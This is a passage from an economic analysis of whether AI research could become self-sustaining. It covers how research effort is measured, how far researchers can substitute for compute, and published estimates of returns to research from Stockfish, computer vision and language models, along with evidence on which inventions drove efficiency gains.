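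More compute has a similar effect, because researchers can test ideas that previously needed more compute than they had. How much this matters depends on whether good ideas resemble one another. Cunningham (2025), in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, points out that if every idea is an independent random draw, cleverness doesn't help and the only constraint is how many tests researchers can run. If good ideas are similar, a capable AI system could infer which ideas to test and need far fewer tests.

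Past growth in compute may therefore have hidden some of the difficulty. Suppose research effort doubles every year, efficiency rises 2.8-fold a year and there is no duplication. The steady-growth identity then gives a β of 2/3 and an r of 1.5. Now suppose also that compute quadruples every year, and that each quadrupling makes enough new ideas testable to offset the added difficulty from a 41 per cent rise in efficiency. Difficulty then depends only on the rest of the efficiency gain, which is a factor of two a year. The true β is 1, and r with compute held fixed is also 1. That is the threshold value, at which growth on fixed hardware would be steady rather than accelerating, as an r of 1.5 had implied.

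The 41 per cent is an invented figure, and the real one could be close to zero. Companies with a great deal of AI labour could also move towards research that needs fewer experiments. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives this as a reason to expect somewhat faster progress than its equations predict. Better algorithms also allow more experiments, because when efficiency doubles, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given quality. That helps with ideas that researchers can test on small models, but testing an idea that works only in the largest training runs still requires a run of that size.

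## What counts as research effort?

The returns-to-research model represents research effort as a single number, E. Laboratories use researchers, chips for experiments and, increasingly, AI agents, so anyone who fits the model has to decide what to count. Under steady growth, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, so this choice can affect whether r comes out above or below 1, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

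### Papers, people and experiments

Papers are easy to count, and productive researchers write more of them, so the count adjusts roughly for ability. But it leaves out research that companies keep secret. If secret research has grown faster than published research, a count of papers understates the growth of effort and makes the estimate of r too high. Counting unique authors avoids giving extra credit to people who split one result into several papers. However, a student who helped with one paper then counts as much as someone who works on the subject full time, and longer author lists look like growth in effort.

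Headcount includes people doing secret work. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. These totals also include sales and product staff. If a company hires those staff fastest, as it may after launching a popular product, headcount overstates the growth of research. Headcount also doesn't reflect ability. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers compared a company whose researchers were all as good as its current best employee with one whose researchers were all as good as its current median employee. Their median guess was that the first would make progress six times as fast.

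Experiments are the largest use of chips in research. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development (R&D) compute in 2024, and final training runs took 10 per cent. But the number of experiments a lab can run with a given amount of compute depends on their size. If experiments triple in size along with the models, the lab needs three times the compute to run the same number.

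Counting tests, as Erdil and colleagues did for the chess program Stockfish, comes closest to counting trials in a search model. But each test needs more games as improvements get smaller. Because results vary randomly, detecting an improvement half as large takes about four times as many games. A count of tests therefore understates the growth of effort if developers are looking for smaller and smaller gains.

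### Research done elsewhere

Language models depend on ideas from outside language research. For example, transformers use residual connections, which let information skip layers and became popular through image recognition. A count of language papers leaves out the work behind these connections, but adding every image recognition paper would overstate the research effort, since most of that work never helped language models.

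Estimates based on company data have a similar problem because they leave out university research. Suppose a company's own effort rises from 100 to 300 units in a year, while useful university research rises from 400 to 500. The company's effort has tripled, but the total has grown only 1.6-fold. If efficiency also tripled, r is 1 when we count the company alone and 2.3 when we include the universities. But academics can rarely test ideas at the scale of the largest models, so their work may deserve less weight. If we count it at a tenth of its size, r is 1.2.

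Spillovers also matter for forecasts. If one company automates its research and the rest of the field doesn't, only that company's part of total research effort jumps. A forecast that multiplies all the effort behind past progress by the same factor would then overstate the speed-up.

### Weights from shares of spending

To combine researchers and compute into one measure of research effort, we need to know how much each contributes. Suppose a laboratory spends $600 million a year on experiment compute and $300 million on researchers. If it minimises its costs, the last dollar spent on compute adds as much research effort as the last dollar spent on staff, because otherwise it could get more research effort for the same money by moving some of its budget from one to the other. One per cent more compute costs $6 million and one per cent more staff costs $3 million, so the extra compute adds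 twice as much research effort as the extra staff.

If one per cent more of both inputs adds one per cent to effort, the elasticity of effort is two thirds for compute and one third for staff. These are also their shares of spending. Cunningham and colleagues point out that assuming such constant returns does no harm, because E has no natural unit and λ absorbs any departure from them. The growth rate of effort is then

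g_E = s_L·g_L + s_K·g_K

where s_L and s_K are the spending shares of labour and compute, and g_L and g_K are their growth rates. For example, if staff grows 2.5-fold a year (0.92 log points) and compute grows 3.3-fold (1.19), effort grows by 1.10 log points, or threefold. The compute figure is the growth rate of the world's stock of AI chips, so a particular company's could differ.

Epoch AI has broken down the spending of three AI companies in 2025:

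| Company and period | R&D compute | Staff | Compute as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, first three quarters | $142 million | $48 million | 75% |
| Z.ai, first half | $183 million | $72 million | 72% |
| Anthropic, full year | $4.1 billion | $2.9 billion, including other costs | 59% |

A compute weight of about two thirds is a reasonable summary, but the staff figures include people who do no research, which makes the weight too low, and the compute figures include final training runs, which makes it too high. The Anthropic figures also come from press reports of the company's projections.

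Companies may not minimise their costs. In a shortage, a company can't buy all the chips it wants at the going price, and some buy more than their researchers need because they expect to use the chips to serve customers later. Cunningham and colleagues argue that spending shares are still informative even then, because they reflect what a company believes each input is worth.

The formula can also include AI agents, by counting the cost of the compute that runs them. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the share of research spending that goes to this compute. They quote OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, a rise of at least 4.6 log points. This adds 0.05 log points to the growth of effort if the weight is 1 per cent, and 0.46 if it is 10 per cent. The weight must have risen steeply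 over those six months, so the result depends heavily on which month's weight we use.

### Why dollars need a price index

Total spending covers every input, but it changes with prices as well as quantities. Suppose wages rise by 10 per cent in a year, the price of compute falls by 30 per cent, and a laboratory doubles its spending on both researchers and compute. It gets 1.8 times as many researchers and 2.9 times as much compute. With a weight of one third on researchers and two thirds on compute, its research effort has grown 2.5-fold, although its spending has doubled.

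Dividing spending by wages alone, as Bloom and colleagues did for other industries, would give growth of 1.8-fold in this example, because it treats chips as though they had become more expensive along with researchers. The right correction is a price index that weights each price change by its share of spending:

g_E = g_spending − (s_L·g_wages + s_K·g_compute price)

Cunningham and colleagues note that no existing price index fits AI research, because compute prices fall rapidly while wages do not. They suggest that companies publish their total R&D spending along with their own price index.

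### Can researchers replace compute?

We can use spending shares to work out what one per cent more researchers would add, but not what ten times as many would add with the same chips, which is the important case if AI takes over research. The effect of such a large increase depends on how well researchers can make up for a lack of experiments, for example by designing better ones.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this. If researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use σ per cent more compute per researcher. The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function assumes that σ is the same whatever the mix of inputs:

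E = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is experiment compute, L is research labour, and γ is the weight on compute. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case a shortage of one limits how much the other can contribute. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, E = K^γ·L^(1−γ).

The table shows research effort relative to today's as the number of researchers grows and compute stays fixed. Both inputs start at 1, and γ is two thirds.

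| σ | Inputs are | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Strong complements | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.7 | Moderate complements | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 1 | Cobb-Douglas | 2.2 | 10 | none |
| 2.58 | Close substitutes | 3.2 | 170 | none |

If researchers and chips are strong complements, the new researchers have almost nothing to do because all the chips are already in use. The gap between the cases is less than a factor of three after a tenfold increase in researchers, and grows to more than a hundred after a thousandfold increase. The tenfold increase also cuts labour's weight from 33 to 16 per cent if σ is 0.7, so weights taken from today's budgets will be wrong after automation.

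The 0.7 is an estimate for American manufacturing that Epoch AI has used as a guide to AI research. Davidson gives economic estimates equivalent to a σ between 0.45 and 0.87, but expects a higher value for AI, between about 0.83 and 1. The economic studies often cover settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and most look at periods too short for a factory to reorganise. They measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers could also become smarter and faster.

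Davidson also finds it implausible that unlimited superhuman researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold. This argument is sensitive to γ, which Davidson sets at a half. With a σ of 0.83, the ceiling on progress is 32 times today's pace if γ is a half but only 7.6 times if it is two thirds. Someone who accepts the spending shares above must therefore accept either a σ above 0.85 or a ceiling that Davidson finds too low.

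Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected to a low σ on historical grounds. The compute available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, and the labour devoted to frontier research by three or four. If the two were strong complements, labour would have become the bottleneck long ago and companies would be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as it got cheaper, but that share hasn't shrunk. Davidson found this persuasive against a simple CES function whose inputs are labour and compute, but less so against one whose inputs are labour and large experiments, because models have grown so much that the number of large experiments a company can run has changed far less than its compute.

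### Opposite answers from four companies

The only direct estimate of σ for AI research is in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. For each observation, they estimated staff numbers, wages, the rental price of compute and the amount of research compute.

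Their first regression follows directly from the definition of σ:

ln(K/L) = σ·ln(w/p) + constant

where w is the wage and p is the price of a unit of compute. It gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes researchers and compute close substitutes. At that value, a 10 per cent fall in the relative price of compute leads a company to use 31 per cent more compute per employee.

The second regression replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, which is proportional to research compute divided by the compute of a full training run, because researchers may learn little from experiments much smaller than the models they are trying to improve. With training compute added as a control, the regression gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were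 zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

The answers are opposite because the price of a FLOP and the price of a large experiment moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Companies shifted their budgets from staff towards compute over the period. Compute was getting cheaper relative to wages, so in the first regression the shift counts as substitution towards the cheaper input. But training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper, so each near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a larger share of their budgets on experiments, as they would if the experiments were essential.

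Whitfill and Wu give one reason to doubt the first regression. If it were correctly specified, controlling for training compute should not change its estimate, but doing so lowers the estimate from 2.58 to about zero. The original estimate is also sensitive to the data. It drops to 1.49 when they use only the years from 2020, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of compute differently, which would make the inputs mild complements.

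The second regression has a more basic weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so once the regression controls for training compute, the only variation left to explain is in headcount. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed.

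The ratio is in doubt because the estimate for OpenAI that Cunningham and colleagues cite implies nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would change only the constant in the regression, but σ would be affected if the ratio rose or fell over the decade.

### Do better algorithms make experiments cheaper?

Whitfill and Wu also worked out what σ implies if AI does all the research on fixed hardware. If σ is above 1, the condition for explosive growth is still r > 1. If σ is below 1, no value of r is enough unless improvements get easier to find as efficiency rises, which they consider implausible. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the condition is

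(1 − γ)·r > 1

With a compute weight of two thirds, doubling efficiency raises effort by a factor of 2^(1/3), or 1.26, instead of 2, because it doubles AI labour but leaves experiment compute unchanged. This divides the effect of r by three, so an r of 1.5 has the same effect as an r of 0.5 in the model with labour alone, and self-sustaining acceleration would require an r above 3.

Davidson replies that the scarce input is experiments, which take less compute as algorithms improve. Doubling efficiency then doubles both inputs, so effort doubles whatever the value of σ, and the threshold is again r > 1.

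This reply fails if useful experiments have to be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest training run. Developers use efficiency gains to train a more capable model rather than to train the same model on fewer chips. The largest run therefore uses as many chips as before, and an experiment at one per cent of its size also uses as many as before.

The truth may lie in between. Suppose half of the compute weight belongs to small tests, which need less compute as algorithms improve, and half to near-frontier experiments, which don't. Doubling efficiency then raises effort by a factor of 2^(2/3), so two thirds of r counts, and an r of 1.5 would be exactly at the threshold.

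Davidson doubts that near-frontier experiments matter so much. The largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer such experiments than it could ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. A reader of Davidson's post objected that individual companies may not have cut back on experiments. A company that raises its spending per model from $1 million to $100 million can still use half its compute for 500 experiments, each a thousandth of full size. The 2024 estimate for OpenAI supports this objection. It puts the company's compute for experiments at nine times its compute for final runs, enough for 900 experiments that each used one per cent of the final runs' total.

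The effect of a compute shortage also depends on which research tasks AI can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* applies a CES function with σ below 1 to research tasks, some of which only people can do at first. Each 1 per cent improvement in technology shrinks the human-only share by μ per cent, so these tasks limit progress less as AI becomes more capable. But the model leaves out experiment compute, so its estimate of the chance of self-sustaining acceleration doesn't account for a shortage of chips for experiments.

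### Limits to working in parallel

Even with unlimited chips, some research has to happen in sequence. If an improvement takes three month-long experiments, each depending on the result of the last, it takes three months however many researchers work on it. The duplication exponent λ captures this only in part. With λ at 0.5, a million times the effort still makes efficiency grow a thousand times as fast, and there is no limit to how fast it can grow as effort increases.

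Phil Trammell, an economist at Stanford University and Epoch AI, has proposed a different equation, in which research effort and existing efficiency are complements. A simple version is

dA/dt = θ·(A^ρ + E^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ below zero

This is the CES function again, with efficiency in place of compute. When effort is very large, the term E^ρ becomes negligible and dA/dt approaches θ·A. The growth rate of efficiency therefore can't exceed θ, no matter how many researchers there are.

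For example, suppose ρ is −1, efficiency currently triples every year, and we choose units in which E equals A today. The growth rate is then θ·E/(A + E), which today is half its maximum. Ten times the effort raises the growth rate by 82 per cent, and a million times the effort only doubles it, so that efficiency grows ninefold a year. If effort stays constant, growth slows as A rises, so the equation also allows for rising difficulty.

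Unlike the law of motion, this simple version of the equation gives steady exponential growth when AI does the research and E is proportional to A, so efficiency never becomes infinite at a finite date. Raising the whole bracket to a higher power could restore the acceleration. A limit on parallel work can therefore still allow acceleration, but it rules out an arbitrarily large jump on the day AI takes over the research. The value of ρ is hard to estimate from past data because research effort has never suddenly grown a thousandfold.

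Davidson has considered another formula, in which progress depends on the logarithm of researchers and experiments combined. This would put a tenfold speed-up practically out of reach. Davidson doesn't believe the formula because it would imply that expanding research in other sciences becomes useless beyond a certain point, which has never happened. But other sciences have expanded over decades, which gave researchers time to finish one round of experiments before starting the next. A company that automated its research within a few months would not have that time unless it could also shorten each experiment.

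## What returns to research have been estimated?

Most published estimates of the returns to research (r) for AI software have central values between 0.8 and 2. Nearly all have intervals that include 1, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Researchers make these estimates by fitting the law of motion to records of efficiency and research effort. These records are poor for most kinds of software, and some consist of a single growth rate.

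### Four methods and the data they need

The simplest way to estimate returns to research is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort, which needs only two averages. Erdil and colleagues show that when growth isn't steady, this method works reasonably well if effort keeps rising and the duplication exponent λ is large, but it can mislead badly if λ is small.

Regression can estimate λ and the difficulty term β separately. Taking logarithms of the law of motion gives

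ln g_A = ln θ − β ln A + λ ln E

where g_A is the growth rate of efficiency. This equation is linear in the unknowns, so ordinary least squares can fit it. There are three unknowns, so the researcher needs growth rates for at least three periods, and more if progress is noisy. Efficiency must rise in every period, because zero and negative numbers have no logarithm. Efficiency and effort must also follow different paths. If the correlation between ln A and ln E is ρ, a sample is worth only 1 − ρ² of its size for separating λ from β.

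Maximum likelihood estimation adds random noise to the law and finds the parameters that make the observed record most probable. It works even if efficiency fell in some years, but it needs plenty of data and a realistic model of the noise. Erdil and colleagues treat extra effort as though it made time pass faster. If λ is 1, doubling the effort for a month has the same effect as letting two months pass, so expected progress doubles but the typical random deviation grows by only 41 per cent.

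Bayesian updating starts with a probability distribution for each parameter and revises it using the data. It works even with a single data point, but the result then depends heavily on the starting distribution, and nobody can check whether the law fits.

With a longer record, researchers can also test whether the effort they counted affects progress. Erdil and colleagues did this for the US economy from 1948 to 2014, using Bloom and Jones's data. Their estimate of r, about 0.25, is close to the 0.27 obtained by dividing the growth rates. But productivity and research effort have a correlation of 0.974, so 67 years of data separate the exponents only about as well as three years of uncorrelated data would. They could not reject a λ of zero (p = 0.13), which would mean that the counted research contributed nothing. The estimate of r is therefore convincing only if one already believes that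 this research drives productivity.

### The Stockfish study

The chess program Stockfish has far better records than any other software in the survey. Its developers estimate how many Elo rating points each new version gains, and they have separately measured how many points the program gains from running faster. Erdil and colleagues used the second relation to convert rating gains into compute:

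efficiency gain = e^(Elo gain/143)

By this formula, a version rated 99 points higher is twice as efficient, because the old version would need about twice the computation to play as well. The conversion gave them 255 data points on efficiency since 2013. They measured effort using daily counts of tests from Fishtest, the project's testing platform.

Noise that follows a bell curve almost never produces a jump like the one from the neural network in 2020, so they used a family of distributions that allows occasional large gains. Maximum likelihood then gave these results:

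| Parameter | Best fit | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.476 | 0.066 |
| λ | 0.392 | 0.079 |
| r = λ/β | 0.825 | 0.15 |

A λ of 0.39 means that doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by only 31 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for r runs from about 0.53 to 1.12, so the true value could be above 1, but the estimate of 2.4 from dividing the growth rates is far outside the interval.

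Effort has a statistically significant effect in these data (p = 0.004), unlike in the US data. Erdil and colleagues also fitted the law to the first 80 per cent of the data and used it to predict the rest. The later data were about 16 times as probable under the version with an effect of effort as under the version without one. This is modest support for an effect, and they chose the 80 per cent cut-off so that the 2020 jump would fall in the fitted part.

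The significant effect still may not be causal. Developers may run more tests when improvements are coming easily, in which case progress would be causing the extra testing. The usual remedy is to find a factor that affects progress only by changing the number of tests. A gift of computers made for unrelated reasons might be one example. Erdil and colleagues looked for such a factor but found none that was suitable.

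Epoch AI gives the Stockfish estimate more weight than the estimate for any other field because of the Stockfish data. The study also measures the computation needed to run a program, which is closer to what matters for AI research labour than training efficiency is. However, improving a chess program doesn't involve anything like the training run of a large language model, so λ and β could be quite different for AI.

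### Four fields with one growth rate each

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of efficiency growth, so they used Bayesian updating. They measured effort by counting the different authors who published on each subject. Two of the fields are outside machine learning: SAT solvers, which work out whether a logical formula can be true, and linear programming, a kind of optimisation.

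| Field | Efficiency doubles every | r (median) | 90% interval | Ratio of growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |

The starting distribution for r had a median of 1 and a 90 per cent interval from 0.03 to 37.5, so a single data point narrowed it a great deal. But much of the narrowing comes from the assumption, built into Erdil and colleagues' starting distributions, that growth is typically steady. Under steady growth, the ratio of growth rates is r. The data constrain the separate exponents much less. For vision, the interval for λ runs from 0.29 to 6, with a median of 1.4.

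The high value for SAT solvers rests on a very rough two-year doubling time that no one measured in the solvers themselves. Erdil and colleagues inferred it from a two-year doubling time for hardware and a study that found better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

The vision estimate depends on how the field is defined. It counts only people who wrote papers about both computer vision and deep learning, a group that was small in 2012 and, judging by the ratio in the table, grew about 1.9-fold a year. A count of everyone working on computer vision would have grown more slowly. If it had grown by 20 per cent a year, for instance, the ratio would be about 5. The vision figure is also for training efficiency, while the reinforcement learning figure is for the number of examples needed, so an r of 1 is not the exact threshold for acceleration in either case.

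### Estimates since 2025

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's best guess, published by Forethought, is that r is between 1 and 4. They started with Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for vision and compared it with an estimate for algorithms in general. A survey of many classes of algorithm had found a median efficiency gain of 28 per cent a year on large problems. US programming jobs and computer-science degrees grew by about 7 per cent a year over a similar period, and the ratio of the two rates gives an r of 4. Eth and Davidson then raised their estimate by up to a factor of two for post-training and for methods that make models run faster, and by perhaps another factor of two for new capabilities that efficiency figures don't measure.

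These two factors are judgements. The post-training factor is right only if research on post-training grew no faster than research on everything else, but it probably did grow faster because it started from almost nothing. Eth and Davidson also lowered the whole range to about 0.5 to 2 for the case of fixed hardware, because all the progress in their data happened while compute was growing.

Davidson and Houlden later used a central value of 1.2, again based on vision. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill repeated the Bayesian analysis using papers as the measure of effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives their results as 1.26 for vision and 1.89 for language models.

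Ho and Whitfill also tried company inputs. Since late 2022, OpenAI's staff had grown by 0.85 log points a year and its spending on compute by 1.3. With a weight of two thirds on compute, effort grew by

0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

log points a year. Efficiency grew threefold, or by 1.10 log points, so r is 1.10/1.15 = 0.96. Replacing papers with company inputs therefore halves the estimate for language models.

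Cunningham and colleagues get almost the same answer with rounder numbers. They assume that efficiency, staff and chips each grew threefold a year, so r is ln 3/ln 3 = 1, whatever the weights on staff and chips.

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, acceleration sustains itself only if r, multiplied by the response of capability to efficiency and by the response of research effort to capability, exceeds 1. An r of 1 is therefore not enough by itself. They estimate that one log point of efficiency adds about 6.5 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. If r is 1, each point must raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or 15 per cent, for acceleration to sustain itself. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Even if its engineers had become four times as productive over that period, as some reported in a survey, the gain would be only 9 per cent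 a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

### Efficiency and capability as separate conditions

Most of these estimates treat better AI as equivalent to more AI researchers of the same ability. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability* instead models research as a set of tasks. It separates progress in capability, the share of the tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work that a unit of compute does on those tasks. Doing a task better counts as efficiency, so a system that writes better code for the same money is equivalent to one that writes the same code for less.

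With chips and human researchers fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if both kinds of progress are fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI gets through its own tasks faster and faster, and research then waits for people to do theirs. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks. The two conditions are

r_E = g_ν/g_E > 1

r_C = g_α/[(1 − σ)·g_E] > 1

Here g_ν is the growth rate of efficiency on a fixed set of tasks, g_α is the rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks, and g_E is the growth rate of research effort. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1. The efficiency condition applies the familiar condition to inference. The capability condition compares effort with the maximum that research could achieve if AI labour were unlimited and only the human-only tasks limited progress. With σ at 0.61, which Tadepalli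 takes from an economic model of automation, halving the human-only share raises that maximum about sixfold.

For efficiency, Tadepalli averages four growth rates, in log points a year. The rate based on falling inference prices (1.17) gets half the weight. The rates for language-model pretraining (0.99) and computer vision (0.92), and a low estimate that excludes scale-dependent innovations (0.09), get a sixth each. The average is 0.92, and staff at AI companies grew by 0.86 log points a year, so the return, r_E, is 0.92/0.86 = 1.07. Dropping the low estimate would raise r_E to 1.26, and counting experiment compute as part of effort would lower it to 0.80.

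Measuring the capability condition is harder because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes half the time. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a growth rate of 1.93, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software. The lengths of METR's tasks suggest that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work, which corresponds to an exponent of 1.31. The result is

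r_C = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93)/(0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

The exponent comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours. Fitting to all tasks longer than one hour gives an exponent of 0.52 and an r_C of about 1.4. The estimate also depends on the assumption that AI research has the same mix of long and short tasks as METR's tests.

To see how these uncertainties combine, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of inputs from the ranges in the literature:

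| Conditions met | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 per cent as the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration. A more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of draws. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress met both conditions, but 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest did. Better efficiency data would therefore be especially valuable.

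### Threefold or tenfold progress

The estimate of r depends heavily on the choice of efficiency estimate because r is proportional to the growth rate in log points. Replacing threefold yearly progress with the tenfold that Anson Ho now considers most likely multiplies r by ln 10/ln 3, or about 2.1. The table below shows several efficiency estimates divided by three measures of effort that Tadepalli reports.

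| Yearly efficiency gain | r, staff across the whole sector (+23% a year) | r, staff at leading companies (2.4-fold) | r, company staff and compute (3.2-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 3-fold | 5.3 | 1.3 | 0.96 |
| 6-fold | 8.7 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 10-fold | 11 | 2.7 | 2.0 |

These combinations all use published figures but range from far below the threshold to far above it. The values in the staff-only columns are high partly because those columns leave out growth in compute. Even the 2.0 in the bottom right-hand corner would count as only 0.67 if experiment compute stayed fixed and had the two-thirds weight in research.

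In Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, an r of 2.1 would lower the requirement from 15 to about 7 per cent per index point. That is less than the 9 per cent from the survey, so their conclusion that acceleration is not yet self-sustaining would no longer follow. But if efficiency grew faster than they assumed, so did effective compute, and each log point of effective compute must have added less than 6.5 points of capability, which would raise the requirement again.

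### Why so many estimates are close to 1

| Source | r | Interval or range | Based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Chess, tests |
| The same | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | Vision, authors |
| Forethought | none given | 1–4 | Vision, algorithms in general, judgement |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Vision |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Vision, papers |
| The same | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Language models, papers |
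| The same | 0.96 | none given | Language models, company staff and compute |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 1 | none given | Language models, company staff and compute |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Mostly inference prices, company staff |

Five of these nine rows have central values between 0.96 and 1.26, but they are not independent replications because they share many of their inputs. The vision estimates rely on the same nine-month halving time, whose 95 per cent interval runs from 4 to 25 months. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.26 would become 2.8 if the true halving time were 4 months and 0.45 if it were 25 months, and the other vision estimates would shift in the same direction. The narrow range of the vision estimates, from 1.2 to 1.44, therefore greatly understates the uncertainty.

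The language-model estimates also share sources. Ho and Whitfill's company estimate and Cunningham and colleagues' estimate both use a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, and Tadepalli gives the pretraining study behind that figure a sixth of the weight. Tadepalli takes OpenAI's staff growth from Ho and Whitfill and, like Cunningham and colleagues, uses Epoch AI's headcount data. Whitfill is also one of Cunningham's co-authors. The estimates of 0.96 and 1 therefore rest on essentially the same observation, that efficiency and company inputs both grew about threefold a year.

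Returns to research do not tend towards 1 in general. They are about 0.25 for the US economy and 3.5 for SAT solvers, and Forethought cites an estimate of about 5 for the chips used in AI. The Bayesian studies used a prior with a median of 1, which may have pulled some of their estimates towards 1. For example, the median estimate for linear programming is 1.08, but the estimate from growth rates alone is 1.51.

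Of the estimates near 1, only the one for Stockfish uses both efficiency data and effort data that are separate from the others'. For language models, inference prices at least provide a separate measure of efficiency. Using prices as the only efficiency measure, with Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, gives an r of 1.4, and the 90 per cent interval for the price trend gives a range of 0.5 to 2.2.

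## How much of the measured gain comes from more training compute and better data?

All these estimates of r attribute the whole rise in efficiency to research effort. But if most of that rise came from a few inventions that help more in larger training runs, much of it came from companies buying chips, and the same researchers would not have achieved it with smaller runs. Training data also improved, partly through spending that the usual measures of research effort leave out.

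### Small gains from most inventions

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* looks for the inventions behind Ho and colleagues' estimate, which implies that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers first ran ablations, in which they replaced one modern component at a time in a 3.6-million-parameter transformer with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

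| Modern component | Efficiency gain over the older version |
|---|---|
| Activation function (how each unit responds to its input) | 1.17-fold |
| Position encoding (how the model keeps track of word order) | 1.44-fold |
| Normalisation (rescaling of signals) before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
| Learning-rate schedule (how fast the weights change as training goes on) | less than 1.05-fold |

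These gains also overlap, so multiplying the results of separate ablations overstates progress. Those results implied that a transformer with four older components would need about 3.5 times as much compute as the modern one, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. An older component may perform worse in a modern transformer than it does alongside other older components.

They took estimates from other papers for components they couldn't easily test. For example, they credited mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, with a twofold gain. Even with these estimates, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain in small models, which leaves a factor of more than 200 unexplained. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports a similarly modest gain, with three widely used improvements together making a small version of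 GPT-2 about 3.5 times as efficient.

### Two inventions that pay off more at scale

The MIT researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes and fitted a scaling law to each design. They put the irreducible loss at 1.9. A tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss above that level by 14 per cent for the LSTM and 19 per cent for the transformer, so the transformer's advantage grew from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶.

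The fitted exponents are 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer trained with compute C:

LSTM compute / C ∝ C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) = C^0.39

Every tenfold increase in C multiplies the efficiency gain by about 2.4. A transformer with the older components had an exponent of 0.089, nearly the same as the modern transformer's, so the later refinements moved the curve without making it much steeper.

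The other scale-dependent invention is a better balance between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Two years later, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a formula by which following the older advice wastes almost no compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but multiplies the compute needed by 3.4 at 10²² and by 18 at 10²⁴. These figures are calculated rather than measured. They assume that the Chinchilla law is exactly right and that developers would have kept following the older advice, even though anyone planning a run of 10²⁴ FLOP had good reason to check it first.

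### How one invention looks like years of progress

Suppose an old design and a new one both score 50 at 10²⁰ FLOP. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points for the old design and 15 for the new one. A company adopts the new design in year 0, invents nothing else, and makes its training runs ten times larger every two years.

| Year | Training compute | Score | Compute the old design would need | Measured efficiency gain |
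|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁰ | 50 | 10²⁰ | 1 |
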